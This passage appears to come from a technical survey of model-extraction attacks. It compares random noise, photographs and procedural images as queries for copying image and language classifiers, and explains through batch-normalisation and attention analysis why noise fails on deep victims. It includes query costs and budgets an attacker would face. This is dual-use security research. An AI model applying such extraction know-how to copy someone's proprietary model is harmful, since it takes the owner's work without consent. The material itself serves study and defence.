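If the victim assigns a fraction $r$ of noise images to a class, collecting $q$ images for that class takes $q/r$ queries on average. Nayak's MNIST victim assigned 233 of 60,000 images to class 1, so collecting 6,000 would take about 1.55 million queries. That is 26 times the size of the finished transfer set, and the attacker would discard 96% of the answers.

Other victims are far worse. Roberts's Fashion MNIST victim classified 12 of 600,000 images as sneakers. At that rate, 6,000 sneakers would take 300 million queries. The six empty CIFAR-10 classes received none of 50,000 images, so the rate for each is unlikely to be above roughly 3 in 50,000. Even at that rate, a quota of 5,000 would take 83 million queries. At 0.012 cents each, the break-even price that Shafran and colleagues calculated for an attack with a trained generator, those queries would cost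 about 10,000 dollars, four times as much as labelling the real CIFAR-10 by hand.

Nayak's team owned the victim networks, so each query took only a moment of computing. They compared balanced and unbalanced sets of the same size, which is the natural comparison for someone compressing a network. A thief cares more about the number of queries. After paying for 1.55 million answers, a thief would be better off using all of them with class weights than discarding most of them to balance the set. The experiment doesn't show whether balanced noise would still do better than the full weighted set.

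Other methods even out the classes without extra queries. Roberts's team gave the rare classes more weight, and Frank and Davis repeated images from classes that had too few. Neither method gives the copy new information about a rare class, so a copy with twelve sneaker-like images still has only those twelve to learn from.

Augmentation also requires more queries, because the attacker must query the victim again for every altered image. Frank and Davis trained for 400 epochs on 50,000 images and ran both networks on each altered version. An attacker copying that procedure through a paid interface would need 20 million queries.

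### Balance is not enough

The notMNIST victim is a problem for any theory based on balance alone. It spread Roberts's noise more evenly across its classes than the other three victims did, yet its copy put the vast majority of real letters into one class.

Class counts record only the victim's top answer, so they can't show whether the images in a class resemble each other or anything the victim was trained on. If a thousand noise images all get the label "J" for the same accidental reason, the copy learns about only a small part of what the victim calls a J. Frank and Davis therefore want the victim to predict all classes equally often, and the images within each class to span as much of that class's region as possible. Noise can meet the first condition and fail the second, which plausibly explains the notMNIST result, though Roberts's team did not examine how varied the images in each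 class were.

Experiments with other artificial images support the second condition. *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* describes a test on MNIST in which a generator made the images. The copy reached 88.01% accuracy with an untrained generator and 88.14% with one trained only to balance the classes. Training the generator only to make images that the victim classified confidently lowered the accuracy to 78.77%, because the classes became unbalanced. Training it for both goals raised the accuracy to 97.25%.

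Frank and Davis also compared balanced and unbalanced sets of 20,000 images drawn by small graphics programs. The balanced set gave a CIFAR-10 copy that was only 1.4 points more accurate. But with their full set of 50,000 images, removing all augmentation and blending cut accuracy from 94% to 32%. Variety seems to matter more than perfect balance once most classes have a reasonable number of images. Plain noise often leaves some classes with no images, which is why balancing helped Nayak's team so much.

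### Why did uniform noise fail for Roberts?

With uniform noise on MNIST, Roberts's copy scored 11.72% and Nayak's scored 81.62%. Both teams used 60,000 images with pixel values drawn between 0 and 1, and both trained their copies on softmax outputs. Nayak's team got 81.62% without selecting images to balance the classes, so balancing can't explain the difference either.

Vo's team has since averaged 96.54% over five runs, using only 20,000 uniform noise images and the victim's labels. Vo and Nayak both used a LeNet-5 as the victim, while Roberts used a different small convolutional network.

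One possible cause is too little training. Roberts's team trained for only 10 epochs in this test, whereas *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Soft Targeted Transfer Set Synthesis* reports 2,000 epochs for all its copies. But Bernoulli noise reached 76.58% in 10 epochs, so this explanation works only if uniform noise takes longer to learn from. It might, because its pixels vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.29 compared with 0.5 for half-and-half Bernoulli noise. Uniform images therefore differ even less from one another, and the victim's answers to them may have been nearly constant.

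The class weights may also be responsible. If the victim assigned only five of the 60,000 images to some class, the usual formula would give each of them a weight of 1,200, and a few such images could disrupt training. This is a guess, because Roberts's team did not report class counts for uniform noise. Repeating their test with more epochs, and then without the weights, would answer most of the question with little effort.

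Vo's result shows that uniform noise and labels alone can be enough to copy a LeNet-5, so Pal and colleagues' failure on MNIST more likely came from the depth and batch normalisation of their victim models.

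## Why does noise fail on deeper networks?

*Activation shift* is the best-supported explanation for why noise fails on deep victims such as Pal's. An activation is the number a neuron outputs for a given input. Training fits each layer's weights to the activations that real images produce in the layer before it. Noise produces activations in a different range, so the weights no longer suit their inputs, and the next layer receives values that are even further off. This error has few layers to build up over in a shallow network, but over dozens of layers it can erase nearly every difference between noise images.

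### One neuron under batch normalisation

Many deep image classifiers use batch normalisation, which works in two ways. During training, the network processes images in batches. If a neuron has the value $h_i$ on image $i$ of a batch of $m$ images, the layer first computes the batch's mean and variance,

$$\mu_B = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i h_i, \qquad \sigma_B^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (h_i - \mu_B)^2,$$

and then outputs

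$$\hat h_i = \gamma\,\frac{h_i - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta.$$

The fraction gives the neuron's values a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the batch, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The learned numbers $\gamma$ and $\beta$ then set the spread and mean to suit the next layer.

In normal use a network may receive only one image at a time, so the layer uses a mean $\mu_r$ and variance $\sigma_r^2$ stored during training:

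$$\hat h_i = \gamma\,\frac{h_i - \mu_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta.$$

The two formulas give nearly the same result on real images, because a large batch of real images has roughly the stored mean and variance. They can differ a lot on noise. For example, suppose a neuron has a stored mean of 4, a stored standard deviation of 2, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and its values on three noise images are 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3.

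| Value before normalisation | With stored averages | After ReLU | With current-batch averages | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −1.98 | 0 | −1.34 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −1.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | −1.53 | 0 | 2.34 | 2.34 |

With stored averages, the neuron outputs zero for all three images, so the next layer can't use it to tell them apart. On real images, if the values follow a bell curve, the same neuron would be active 63% of the time.

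If noise gives a neuron a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of $s$, normalizing with the stored averages turns these into $(m-\mu_r)/\sigma_r$ and $s/\sigma_r$ instead of 0 and 1. In the example they are −1.5 and 0.12, so the values are both off-centre and too similar. Both problems carry over to later layers. If each layer passed on only 80% of the variation it received, about 1% would remain after 20 layers.

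The victim's output then hardly depends on the image. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) describes a similar pattern, in which predictions often converge to a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant tends to be close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. With ten equally common classes, that prediction would be about 10% for each class. If one class always has a slightly higher probability than the others, every noise image gets the same label, which may be why Nayak's CIFAR-10 victim put almost all its noise images into one class.

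Attacks that train a generator can run into the same problem, because an untrained generator produces noise. *DiMEx* (2026) calls this a "cold start", in which the attacker wastes thousands of early queries because small changes to the image have almost no measurable effect on the victim's output.

### Measuring the shift

Haroush, Hubara and colleagues (2019), in *The Knowledge Within*, devised a way to measure how far a set of images moves a network's layers from their stored averages. They treat the stored and the new activations as two bell curves and compute the divergence between them,

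$$D = \log\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_r} + \frac{\sigma_r^2 + (\mu_r - \mu_B)^2}{2\sigma_B^2} - \frac{1}{2},$$

which is zero when the means and variances match. For the neuron above it is about 106, mainly because the noise values have so little spread.

The team averaged this score over the layers of several 44-layer networks and divided it by the score for each network's own training images. For random images, the ratio was 21.7 on the CIFAR-10 network, 14.8 on the CIFAR-100 network and 4.1 on the SVHN network. For a different collection of photographs, it was only 1.3 on the CIFAR-10 network.

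Random images scored 327.5 on the MNIST network, which looks odd because noise queries can extract small MNIST classifiers well. Each score has a different denominator, so this doesn't mean that the shift was 15 times worse than on CIFAR-10. But the high score fits with Pal's failure on MNIST and suggests that noise works on MNIST only when the victim is small. The low SVHN score may help explain why uniform noise did well against Kariyappa's 20-layer SVHN victim.

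### Switching the victim's normalisation

If the stored averages are the problem, the victim could use the averages of the noise batch instead. Raikwar and Mishra (2022) tested this in *Discovering and Overcoming Limitations of Noise-engineered Data-free Knowledge Distillation* by switching the victim's batch normalisation from evaluation mode to training mode without changing its weights. *A Comprehensive Overhaul of Feature Distillation* (2019) had already recommended training mode for distillation in general, because the copy's features are normally rescaled batch by batch too.

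The victim was a ResNet-34, a 34-layer network with shortcuts between layers, which was 93.29% accurate on CIFAR-10. The noise images came in batches of 256, with each pixel value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The copies were trained on the victim's softmax outputs. The table gives their mean accuracy over three runs, along with results from real training images for comparison.

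| Copy | Real images, stored | Real images, current batch | Noise, stored | Noise, current batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 92.74% | 92.77% | 13.18% | 87.11% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.44% | 92.20% | 13.49% | 85.98% |
| MobileNetV2 | 90.57% | 91.44% | 12.43% | 82.47% |

The last two columns use the same victim, the same depth and the same kind of noise, so depth alone can't explain the failure. Raikwar and Mishra also found that, with noise and stored averages, most neurons near the end of the victim had an average activation close to zero. After the switch, the distribution of activations resembled the one for real images.

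In a further test, they left a random share of the victim's normalisation layers on stored averages and switched the rest. The ResNet-18 copy reached 18.26% with 90% of the layers on stored averages, 57.73% with 75%, and 79.54% with 50%. Switching only a quarter of the layers undid much of the damage. This is good evidence that the shift compounds, since each switched layer re-centres the values before the error can grow.

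The repair also worked on three other datasets, including Food101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes. These are single runs.

| Dataset | Victim and copy | Victim | Copy, real images | Copy, noise, stored | Copy, noise, current batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 | 94.48% | 95.75% | 45.03% | 92.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10, WideResNet-16-8 | 80.6% | 74.1% | 1.2% | 65.7% |
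| Food101 | ResNet-101, ResNet-18 | 73.4% | 67.6% | 0.9% | 54.16% |

Without the switch, the CIFAR-100 and Food101 copies were no better than guessing. The SVHN copy's accuracy was well above chance, and Raikwar and Mishra suggest that noise causes a smaller shift for SVHN. Measurements by Haroush and colleagues support this, though they used a different network.

Noise remained worse than real images even after the repair, by 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on Food101. One likely reason is that batch normalisation corrects each neuron's mean and spread separately, but doesn't restore the combinations of neurons that are active together on a real photograph. A classifier needs those combinations to distinguish a cat from a dog.

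Fine-tuning on 1% of the real training images closed part of the gap, raising the ResNet-34 copy from 87.11% to 89.84% on CIFAR-10 and the Food101 copy from 54.16% to 61.01%. Copies trained on those images alone reached only 35.46% and 9.20%.

### Why an attacker can't simply do the same

The repair requires switching the victim into training mode. A hosted classifier normally runs in evaluation mode, and an ordinary query interface can't change that. Owners also have a reason to avoid training mode, because a customer's result would depend on the other images in the batch. Raikwar and Mishra wanted to compress networks they already held, so they could make the switch freely. For an outsider attacking the same CIFAR-10 victim with the same noise, the relevant result is 13% rather than 87%.

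The copy has a similar problem because its stored averages come from noise. With them, it was barely better than guessing on real images. All the noise results above come from copies that instead used the averages of each batch of test images, which works only if the batches are large and contain a representative mix of classes.

Alternatively, the copy's owner can run some unlabelled test images through it to replace its stored averages, after which it can classify images one at a time. Raikwar and Mishra used 20 batches of 16 images. This requirement is modest, since an owner who uses the copy will soon receive real images, but it means the finished copy isn't quite data-free.

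The method also doesn't help if the victim has no batch normalisation. An outsider can't use it, but some other kinds of artificial noise can exceed 13%. Nayak's selected and augmented noise and Vo's hierarchical noise both did far better on CIFAR-10 without changing the victim's mode.

### Copying one block at a time

Shortening the path that noise takes through the network can also limit the shift. Haroush and colleagues suggested this after using noise to repair compressed networks. They rounded a network's weights and activations to a few bits each, then retrained the rounded copy to imitate the original. Aggressive rounding cut a 44-layer CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.23% to 18.48%. Retraining on Gaussian noise raised it to 70.03%, while retraining on real images raised it to 90.27%.

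Results on ImageNet varied by architecture. Noise raised a rounded ResNet-18 from 53.02% to 63.98%, within five points of the result with real images. A rounded MobileNetV2 recovered only to 36.95%, compared with 68.5% with real images.

These copies started from the victim's own weights, so training had to recover only what rounding had damaged. The researchers also had to freeze the batch normalisation layers, because noise would otherwise have overwritten their stored averages. They proposed cutting the network between normalisation layers and retraining each piece on noise that matched the averages stored at the cut.

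In *Neighbourhood Distillation*, Shao, Moroz and colleagues (2020) showed that a similar approach can train blocks from scratch. They divided a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 into blocks of two convolutional layers. They fed Gaussian noise into each block, trained a new block to reproduce the original block's output, and then joined the new blocks into a full network. They also tried blocks with a narrower inner layer, and compared the results with copying the whole network from noise at once.

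| Relative width | Trained on real images and labels | Noise, block by block | Noise, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 91.60% | 91.51% | 16.00% |
| 0.9 | 91.31% | 88.78% | 12.97% |
| 0.75 | 90.89% | 80.64% | 13.00% |
| 0.5 | 90.17% | 53.40% | 12.74% |

At full width, copying the blocks with noise queries worked almost perfectly. Shao's team attributes this to shallow blocks computing simpler functions, which are easier to learn from unstructured inputs. Activation shift is another possible explanation, since each block receives fresh noise and no error carries over from earlier blocks. Splitting the network into blocks changes both factors at once, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

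The poor results with narrow blocks show how errors build up when the blocks are joined. In a separate test, the team perturbed the weights of a trained ResNet-20 one layer after another. The combined drop in accuracy was smaller than the sum of the individual drops when each layer's perturbation alone lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points, but larger than the sum when each lowered it by about 2 points. A narrow block can't imitate its original closely, and its errors may be large enough that the combined drop exceeds the sum.

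Block-by-block copying helps diagnose why noise fails, but it is not a query attack because it requires feeding chosen values into the victim's hidden layers and reading their outputs. Someone with that much access usually has the weights already.

### Noise patches in a vision transformer

Vision transformers typically use layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each image patch by that patch's own mean and spread. It stores no statistics from training, so there are no stored averages for Raikwar and Mishra's repair to switch. Noise fails on these networks for a related reason, which involves how they compare patches.

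A standard vision transformer turns each of the 196 patches in a 224-by-224 image into a vector. Each attention layer then computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three learned transformations of the patch vectors and $d$ is their length. The softmax gives a set of weights for each patch, and the output is a weighted average over all the patches. If the patches are nearly identical, the weights are all close to 1/196, and every patch receives nearly the same average.

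Li, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Patch Similarity Aware Data-Free Quantization for Vision Transformers*, measured the similarity of two patches after each attention layer by the cosine of the angle between their output vectors $u_i$ and $u_j$:

$$\Gamma(u_i, u_j) = \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Real images gave a wide range of similarities with two peaks. Pairs within the object or within the background formed the high peak, and pairs with one member in each formed the low peak. Gaussian noise gave a single narrow peak at a high similarity in every layer. Li's team explains that attention learns to separate foreground from background, and that noise has neither.

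Two raw 16-by-16 colour patches of Gaussian noise, each a list of 768 numbers, typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the similarity must arise inside the network. A plausible cause is that the first layer responds mostly to smooth patterns, which largely cancel out in noise, leaving the part of the vector that is the same for every patch.

The same paper contains evidence that noise also puts a transformer's activations in the wrong range. To round a network to eight bits, Li's team set the range of values each layer could represent from its activations on 32 images. Rounding lowered DeiT-B's ImageNet accuracy from 81.85% to 78.61% when those images were real and to 14.72% when they were noise. For Swin-T, the accuracies after rounding were 74.22% and 0.62%. The gap was much smaller for ViT-B (36.65% and 31.63%), but rounding damaged that network badly even with real images.

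Yavuz and colleagues tested whether more varied patches would make a copy more accurate. They adjusted the pixels of Gaussian noise until the patches in each image had different features, which raised the copy's accuracy on ImageNet from 21.6% to 75.2%. Patch similarity may be only part of the problem, because making whole images differ from one another instead gave 68.4%, and both methods also smoothed the pixels. The adjustments require gradients through the victims, which an outsider can't compute from queries, and the resulting images are no longer noise.

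### Random text

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of static is a random sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. *DP-KFC* (2026) uses such sequences to estimate a transformer's internal statistics without data. It rejects white noise fed directly into the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, because the resulting vectors don't correspond to real tokens. Its random sequences vary in length and include the special markers the model requires. This makes the inputs valid, but it doesn't show that a copy trained on the model's outputs for them would learn much.

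Random text does work in at least one case. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), citing a 2020 experiment, reports that random queries can be enough to copy services built on BERT, a public language model. An attacker can start the copy from the same pretrained network and learn only the service's particular task. This probably explains much of why random queries work better here than on image classifiers that attackers copy from scratch.

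Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, tested milder noise on language models. They trained small models to imitate larger ones on web text. For the first part of training, they mixed each input token with eight random tokens, using random weights whose size they could vary. When the small model had 135 million parameters, moderate noise lowered its final loss by an average of 0.015 nats over three runs, almost as much as the 0.017 nats that imitation itself had gained over ordinary training.

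Too much noise made the copy worse than one trained only on clean text. For a larger copy with 500 million parameters, the best noise level was 0.75. At 1.2, the loss of the model being copied rose by 3.5 nats on the text, and its predictions no longer helped train the copy. Even the noisiest inputs contained real text, and every copy finished its training on clean text. The results therefore don't show whether random tokens alone could train a copy of a modern language model from scratch.

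## How does noise compare with natural images?

Photographs make better queries than noise in most experiments that compared them, even when the photographs are unrelated to the victim's task. The size of the gap depends heavily on that task. For a victim that read house numbers, copies trained with photographs were about 12 points more accurate than copies trained with noise. For a victim that identified aircraft types, photographs produced a good copy, while noise produced one no more accurate than chance. The photographs also need to be varied, because a narrow collection can do worse than noise.

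### Copying with public photographs

Correia-Silva and colleagues sent their three million public photographs to three kinds of classifier: one for facial expressions, one for objects, and one for pedestrian crossings in satellite images. The victims returned only labels, yet each copy reached at least 93.7% of its victim's performance. Further training on a smaller set of images from the victim's subject area raised this to at least 98.6%. The team also copied Microsoft's commercial emotion-recognition service, reaching at least 97.3% of its performance.

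These ratios make the attack look slightly better than it is. Finding a crossing is a yes-or-no question, so random guessing would be right about half the time. ImageNet also contains many everyday objects, so many of the photographs sent to the object classifier were probably close to its subject matter.

Orekondy and colleagues used far fewer queries, 60,000 per victim, but their victims returned softmax outputs. The victims were 34-layer networks that did quite different tasks, including grading eye disease from retinal scans. The table shows the accuracy of copies trained on ImageNet photographs and of copies trained on the victim's own training images.

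| Victim's task | Classes | Classes also in ImageNet | Victim | Copy, victim's own images | Copy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 256 | 42% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Bird species | 200 | 1% | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| Indoor scenes | 67 | 15% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% |
| Retinal disease | 5 | 0% | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% |

The bird result is the most surprising because hardly any of the 200 species appear as classes in ImageNet, yet the copy came within 2.3 accuracy points of one trained on the victim's own bird photographs. The comparison isn't quite even, because the victim had only about 6,000 training images and the attacker sent ten times as many photographs. Replacing ImageNet with another large public collection changed the ratio of the copy's accuracy to the victim's by at most 0.04.

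The retina result is weaker than it looks. The test set has equal numbers of scans in each of the five grades, so guessing scores 20%. The copy recovered about 73% of the victim's advantage over guessing, although its accuracy was 82% of the victim's.

### The head start from pretraining

The copies in both attacks started from *pretrained* networks, which other people had trained on large collections of labelled photographs. These networks already had filters for edges, textures and parts of objects, so the attacker needed the victim's answers mainly to learn how those features map onto the victim's classes. Roberts's copies in the earlier experiments had to learn everything, including the filters, from noise.

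Orekondy's victims, like the copies, had started from ImageNet weights. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, tested how much the attack depends on this shared pretraining. They first repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs and got similar results for objects and birds. They also copied two more pretrained victims, one for CIFAR-10 and one for traffic signs. Then they attacked victims trained from scratch on the same two tasks.

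On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 88.2% accuracy when the victim was pretrained (victim accuracy 94.6%), but only 61.4% when the victim was trained from scratch (84.5%). The copy's accuracy dropped more on traffic signs, from 94.8% to 54.5%, while the victim's fell only from 98.1% to 91.5%.

The victims trained from scratch were also much smaller, with nine and five layers, so pretraining was not the only difference. But mismatched architectures probably explain little of the drop. When Atli and colleagues attacked the pretrained victims using a different pretrained architecture, the copies lost only about five points.

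We therefore can't credit photographs with the whole difference between Orekondy's results and Roberts's. The 61.4% for the CIFAR-10 victim trained from scratch is lower than the 67.4% that Nayak's team got from balanced, augmented noise against a victim of similar accuracy. The two teams trained their copies very differently, and a comparison between queries is much more informative when everything else stays the same.

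### Changing only the queries

*Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) compared image collections with noise as queries to two victims, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on SVHN. The victims had 34 layers according to the main text and 18 according to the appendix. The attacker saw softmax outputs and used at most 50,000 different images from each collection. As a control, the team also sent noise, with each value drawn from a standard normal distribution.

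The CIFAR-10 victim model was 95.5% accurate. Querying it with its own training images produced a copy with 95.2% accuracy, and querying it with CIFAR-100 images produced one with 93.5%. The CIFAR-100 result is less impressive because both datasets come from the same larger collection of small photographs. House numbers from SVHN gave 66.6%, and handwritten digits from MNIST gave 37.2%. Noise gave 10.0%, the same as random guessing.

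The SVHN victim was far easier to copy. The victim was 96.2% accurate, and a copy trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles reached 96.0%. Copies trained on handwritten digits and noise reached 89.5% and 84.1%. A copy trained on house numbers showing only five of the ten digits reached 96.1%. That fits Hinton's finding that a copy can learn to recognise a digit it has never seen, although Hinton's team had to correct the copy's biases first.

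Truong and colleagues concluded that extraction depends largely on how complex the victim's task is, and that for complex tasks the queries must resemble the victim's training data. To test the second point, they blended the CIFAR-10 training images with images from another collection, pixel by pixel:

$$x = (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,x_{\text{other}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the victim receives its own training images, and at $\lambda = 1$ it receives only images from the other collection. The copy's accuracy fell as $\lambda$ rose, for both house numbers and handwritten digits.

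However, images can resemble the victim's training data in subject or in visual properties such as colour and texture. On the SVHN victim, photographs of frogs and trucks beat MNIST's handwritten digits by 6.5 points, so varied colour photographs helped more than images that shared the victim's subject. MNIST images are white strokes on black, with no colour and little texture, so they probably leave much of a colour network unexplored.

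The team tried several training settings, including four temperatures, and reported the best accuracy for at least some of the collections. This is a weakness of the study because an attacker without real test images could not choose settings that way. It probably affects the middling scores more than the extremes, since noise failed on CIFAR-10 at every setting tried.

### From ten classes to a hundred aircraft

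Frank and Davis compared more kinds of images, on more tasks. Their victims were 50-layer networks trained on tasks that included Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object), types of aircraft, breeds of cats and dogs, and EuroSAT (satellite images of ten kinds of land). Besides photographs and noise, they tried *procedural images*, which are drawn by a fixed program and have shapes or textures but no real content. They used up to 50,000 images of each type. Of the procedural images, the best were *shader* images, which came from 1,089 small graphics programs.

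The table combines their results for 18-layer copies with those of Truong's team. It also includes figures from a recent study by Yavuz and colleagues, which measure something slightly different, as explained below. "Other photographs" means house numbers for Truong's CIFAR-10 victim and CIFAR-10 images for the SVHN victim. For Frank and Davis, it means ImageNet photographs from classes outside the victim's task.

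| Study | Victim's task | Victim | Original images | Other photographs | Procedural images | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | SVHN | 96.2% | 96.3% | 96.0% | – | 84.1% |
| Truong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 95.2% | 66.6% | – | 10.0% |
| Frank and Davis | CIFAR-10 | 95.48% | 95.98% | 94.69% | 94.02% | 69.24% |
| Frank and Davis | EuroSAT | 97.80% | 98.60% | 98.55% | 98.45% | 54.55% |
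| Frank and Davis | CIFAR-100 | 77.45% | 78.35% | 76.66% | 73.27% | 22.09% |
| Frank and Davis | Tiny ImageNet | 65.66% | 67.14% | 59.44% | 56.89% | 5.37% |
| Frank and Davis | Cat and dog breeds | 91.39% | 86.80% | 85.01% | 72.59% | 3.43% |
| Frank and Davis | Aircraft | 91.27% | 89.62% | 83.91% | 69.21% | 1.11% |
| Yavuz and colleagues | ImageNet | 78.4–84.0% | 83.2% | – | 66.9% | 22.6% |

Noise produces the worst copy in every row, and the gap is largest when the victim makes fine distinctions. Guessing would score about 1% on the 100 aircraft types and 3% on the 37 breeds, and the noise copies did no better. The Tiny ImageNet copy did about ten times better than guessing, but it would still be useless. ImageNet photographs with no aircraft classes produced a copy of the aircraft model with 83.91% accuracy.

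The number of classes can't be the whole explanation. EuroSAT and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, and EuroSAT was easier to copy with photographs, yet noise did 15 points worse on EuroSAT than on CIFAR-10. Part of the reason may be that land types differ mainly in colour and texture, while plain static has the same fine texture everywhere. Image size also differs between the datasets, and larger static images vary less in their averages.

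In this study, the subject of the photographs made little difference on the coarser tasks. For CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs of the things it depicts gave 94.80%, and photographs of other things gave 94.69%. For cat and dog breeds, photographs of the right breeds helped, giving 90.65% against 85.01%. For aircraft, ImageNet's aircraft photographs did worse than its other photographs, giving 71.98% against 83.91%. But ImageNet has only about 3,900 suitable aircraft photographs, and the other set had 50,000, so quantity may have outweighed relevance.

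Frank and Davis's augmentation takes about 20 million queries, for photographs as well as for noise, which would be expensive for an attacker. Orekondy's attack used 60,000. Frank and Davis's results show how well each kind of image can work when queries are plentiful, and an attacker with a smaller budget would probably do worse with all of them.

### When photographs lose to static

Photographs were the worst queries for copying Frank and Davis's CIFAR-10 victim model. The copy made with pictures of aircraft had 11.39% accuracy and the one made with pictures of cats and dogs had 30.85%, compared with 69.24% for the copy made with noise.

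The likely reason is class balance. CIFAR-10 has a class for aeroplanes, and the victim presumably assigned nearly all the aircraft photographs to it. On a scale from 0 (the victim uses only one class) to 1 (it uses all classes equally), the aircraft photographs scored 0.116 and the shader images scored 0.939.

Frank and Davis checked this by making small adversarial changes to the aircraft photographs so that the victim assigned them to other classes. The copy's accuracy rose from 11.39% to 88.14%, although the images still came from photographs of aircraft. This is good evidence that the original photographs failed for lack of coverage. An outsider could not easily repeat the test, because such changes normally require the victim's gradients.

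Atli and colleagues had the same problem when they used retina scans to attack their other four victims, and the copies' accuracies ranged from 3.9% to 41.9%. Even with ImageNet photographs, coverage affected accuracy on individual classes. The CIFAR-10 victim classified few of the 100,000 photographs as deer or horses, and the copy's accuracy fell furthest below the victim's on those two classes. On horses, the victim was right 96% of the time and the copy 79%.

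Varied photographs can also do badly, as a small experiment on MNIST shows. Frank and Davis trained a digit classifier that reduces each image to two numbers before classifying it, so they could plot the results as a map. CIFAR-10 photographs covered only some of the ten digits' regions, and the copy trained on them scored 38.78%. Shader images reached all ten regions, and the copy trained on those scored 92.89%. Several groups got more than 80% on MNIST with plain noise.

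The two-number bottleneck makes this network unusual, so the result is only weak evidence against photographs. Kulkarni's team used photographs to copy an ordinary convolutional MNIST network and reached 98.1%. But an attacker can't assume that any set of photographs will work. Counting the victim's answers by class is an easy check that requires no real test data, and it would have shown immediately that the aircraft set was unsuitable.

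### Images from a program

An attacker can generate procedural images as easily as noise, without any photographs or knowledge of the victim's training data. In Frank and Davis's experiments, these images closed most of the gap between noise and the original training data. The shader images came within 2 points of the original data on CIFAR-10, about 5 on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on EuroSAT. They also beat photographs of food on all six tasks except aircraft.

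Even the simplest programs did much better than noise. Leaves, a set of randomly arranged circles, squares and triangles in plain colours without texture, gave 92.08% on CIFAR-10 and 66.02% on CIFAR-100, compared with 69.24% and 22.09% for noise. Frank and Davis attribute this gain to the lines and corners in the images, and the further gain from shaders to texture and greater variety. This agrees with the effect of blotches on Roberts's MNIST copies and of hierarchical noise on Vo's CIFAR-10 copies.

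But leaves fell well behind on the finer tasks, with 40.71% on aircraft and 28.03% on Tiny ImageNet. The gap also widened with stronger victims. When the CIFAR-10 victim was a vision transformer with 98.54% accuracy, a copy trained on the original images reached 97.51%, while one trained on shader images reached 83.30%. Training three times as long added more than 7 points, so slower learning explains part of the gap.

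The distinction between noise and procedural images is partly a convention. A program that scatters coloured shapes at random also samples from a fixed distribution, as noise does, without using real data or the model's earlier outputs. In practice, the two differ in how strongly neighbouring pixels are correlated. An attacker without photographs has little reason to use only independent pixels, since a few more lines of code would add edges.

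### A thousand images or a million

Yavuz and colleagues asked how much the number of images matters. Their procedural images, *Dead Leaves*, belong to the same family of random overlapping shapes. They also made an optimised version that combines the two pixel adjustments they had tried on noise, one for patches and one for whole images. The table gives the copy's accuracy on ImageNet.

| Images used for copying | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
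|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 21.1% | 21.6% | 22.7% | 22.6% |
| Fractals | 28.0% | 27.1% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Dead Leaves | 64.7% | 66.6% | 67.1% | 66.9% |
| Optimised Dead Leaves | 74.1% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.2% |
| Real ImageNet photographs | 72.6% | 77.0% | 81.7% | 83.2% |

Beyond 10,000 images, results improved much only with real photographs and fractals, and fractals remained far behind. Dead Leaves levelled off almost as early as noise. This suggests that noise and Dead Leaves images have limited variety, so once the copy has learned from it, further images add little new. The training procedure also cropped, flipped and recoloured the images, so even a thousand gave the copy many different views.

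With very few images, artificial ones can beat real ones. A thousand optimised images gave a slightly better copy than a thousand photographs. When the copy was a smaller transformer, a thousand plain Dead Leaves images also beat photographs, with 55.8% against 53.7%. With a million images, photographs were far ahead, with 80.8% against 59.2% for Dead Leaves.

Structure alone doesn't guarantee success. Like Dead Leaves, fractals are generated by a formula and contain shapes, but the copies made with them performed much more like those made with noise. The ranking was similar when the task was to mark out the objects in a photograph. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct regions, a copy made with a million noise images scored 8.3, compared with 10.9 for fractals, 29.1 for Dead Leaves and 39.0 for photographs.

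These numbers are good for ranking the kinds of images, but they are not the accuracy a thief would get, since the copies learned from the victims' internal features. The researchers also used real ImageNet photographs, with their correct labels, to train the simple classifier that measured accuracy. Such a classifier can extract something useful even from poor features, so part of the 22.6% for noise may reflect the labelled photographs more than anything the copy learned from static.

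The optimised images are even harder for an attacker to obtain, because making them requires the victims' gradients. The choice of starting image hardly matters, since the optimisation supplies nearly all the structure that noise lacks. A million optimised images of Gaussian noise gave 77.3%, less than a point below optimised Dead Leaves.

### Why do the noise scores disagree?

On CIFAR-10, Truong's noise copy scored 10.0% and Frank and Davis's scored 69.24%, although both used normally distributed noise on a deep victim that returned softmax outputs. Other results for unaided outsiders lie in between, such as 13.99% for Vo's uniform noise and 14.38% for Nayak's.

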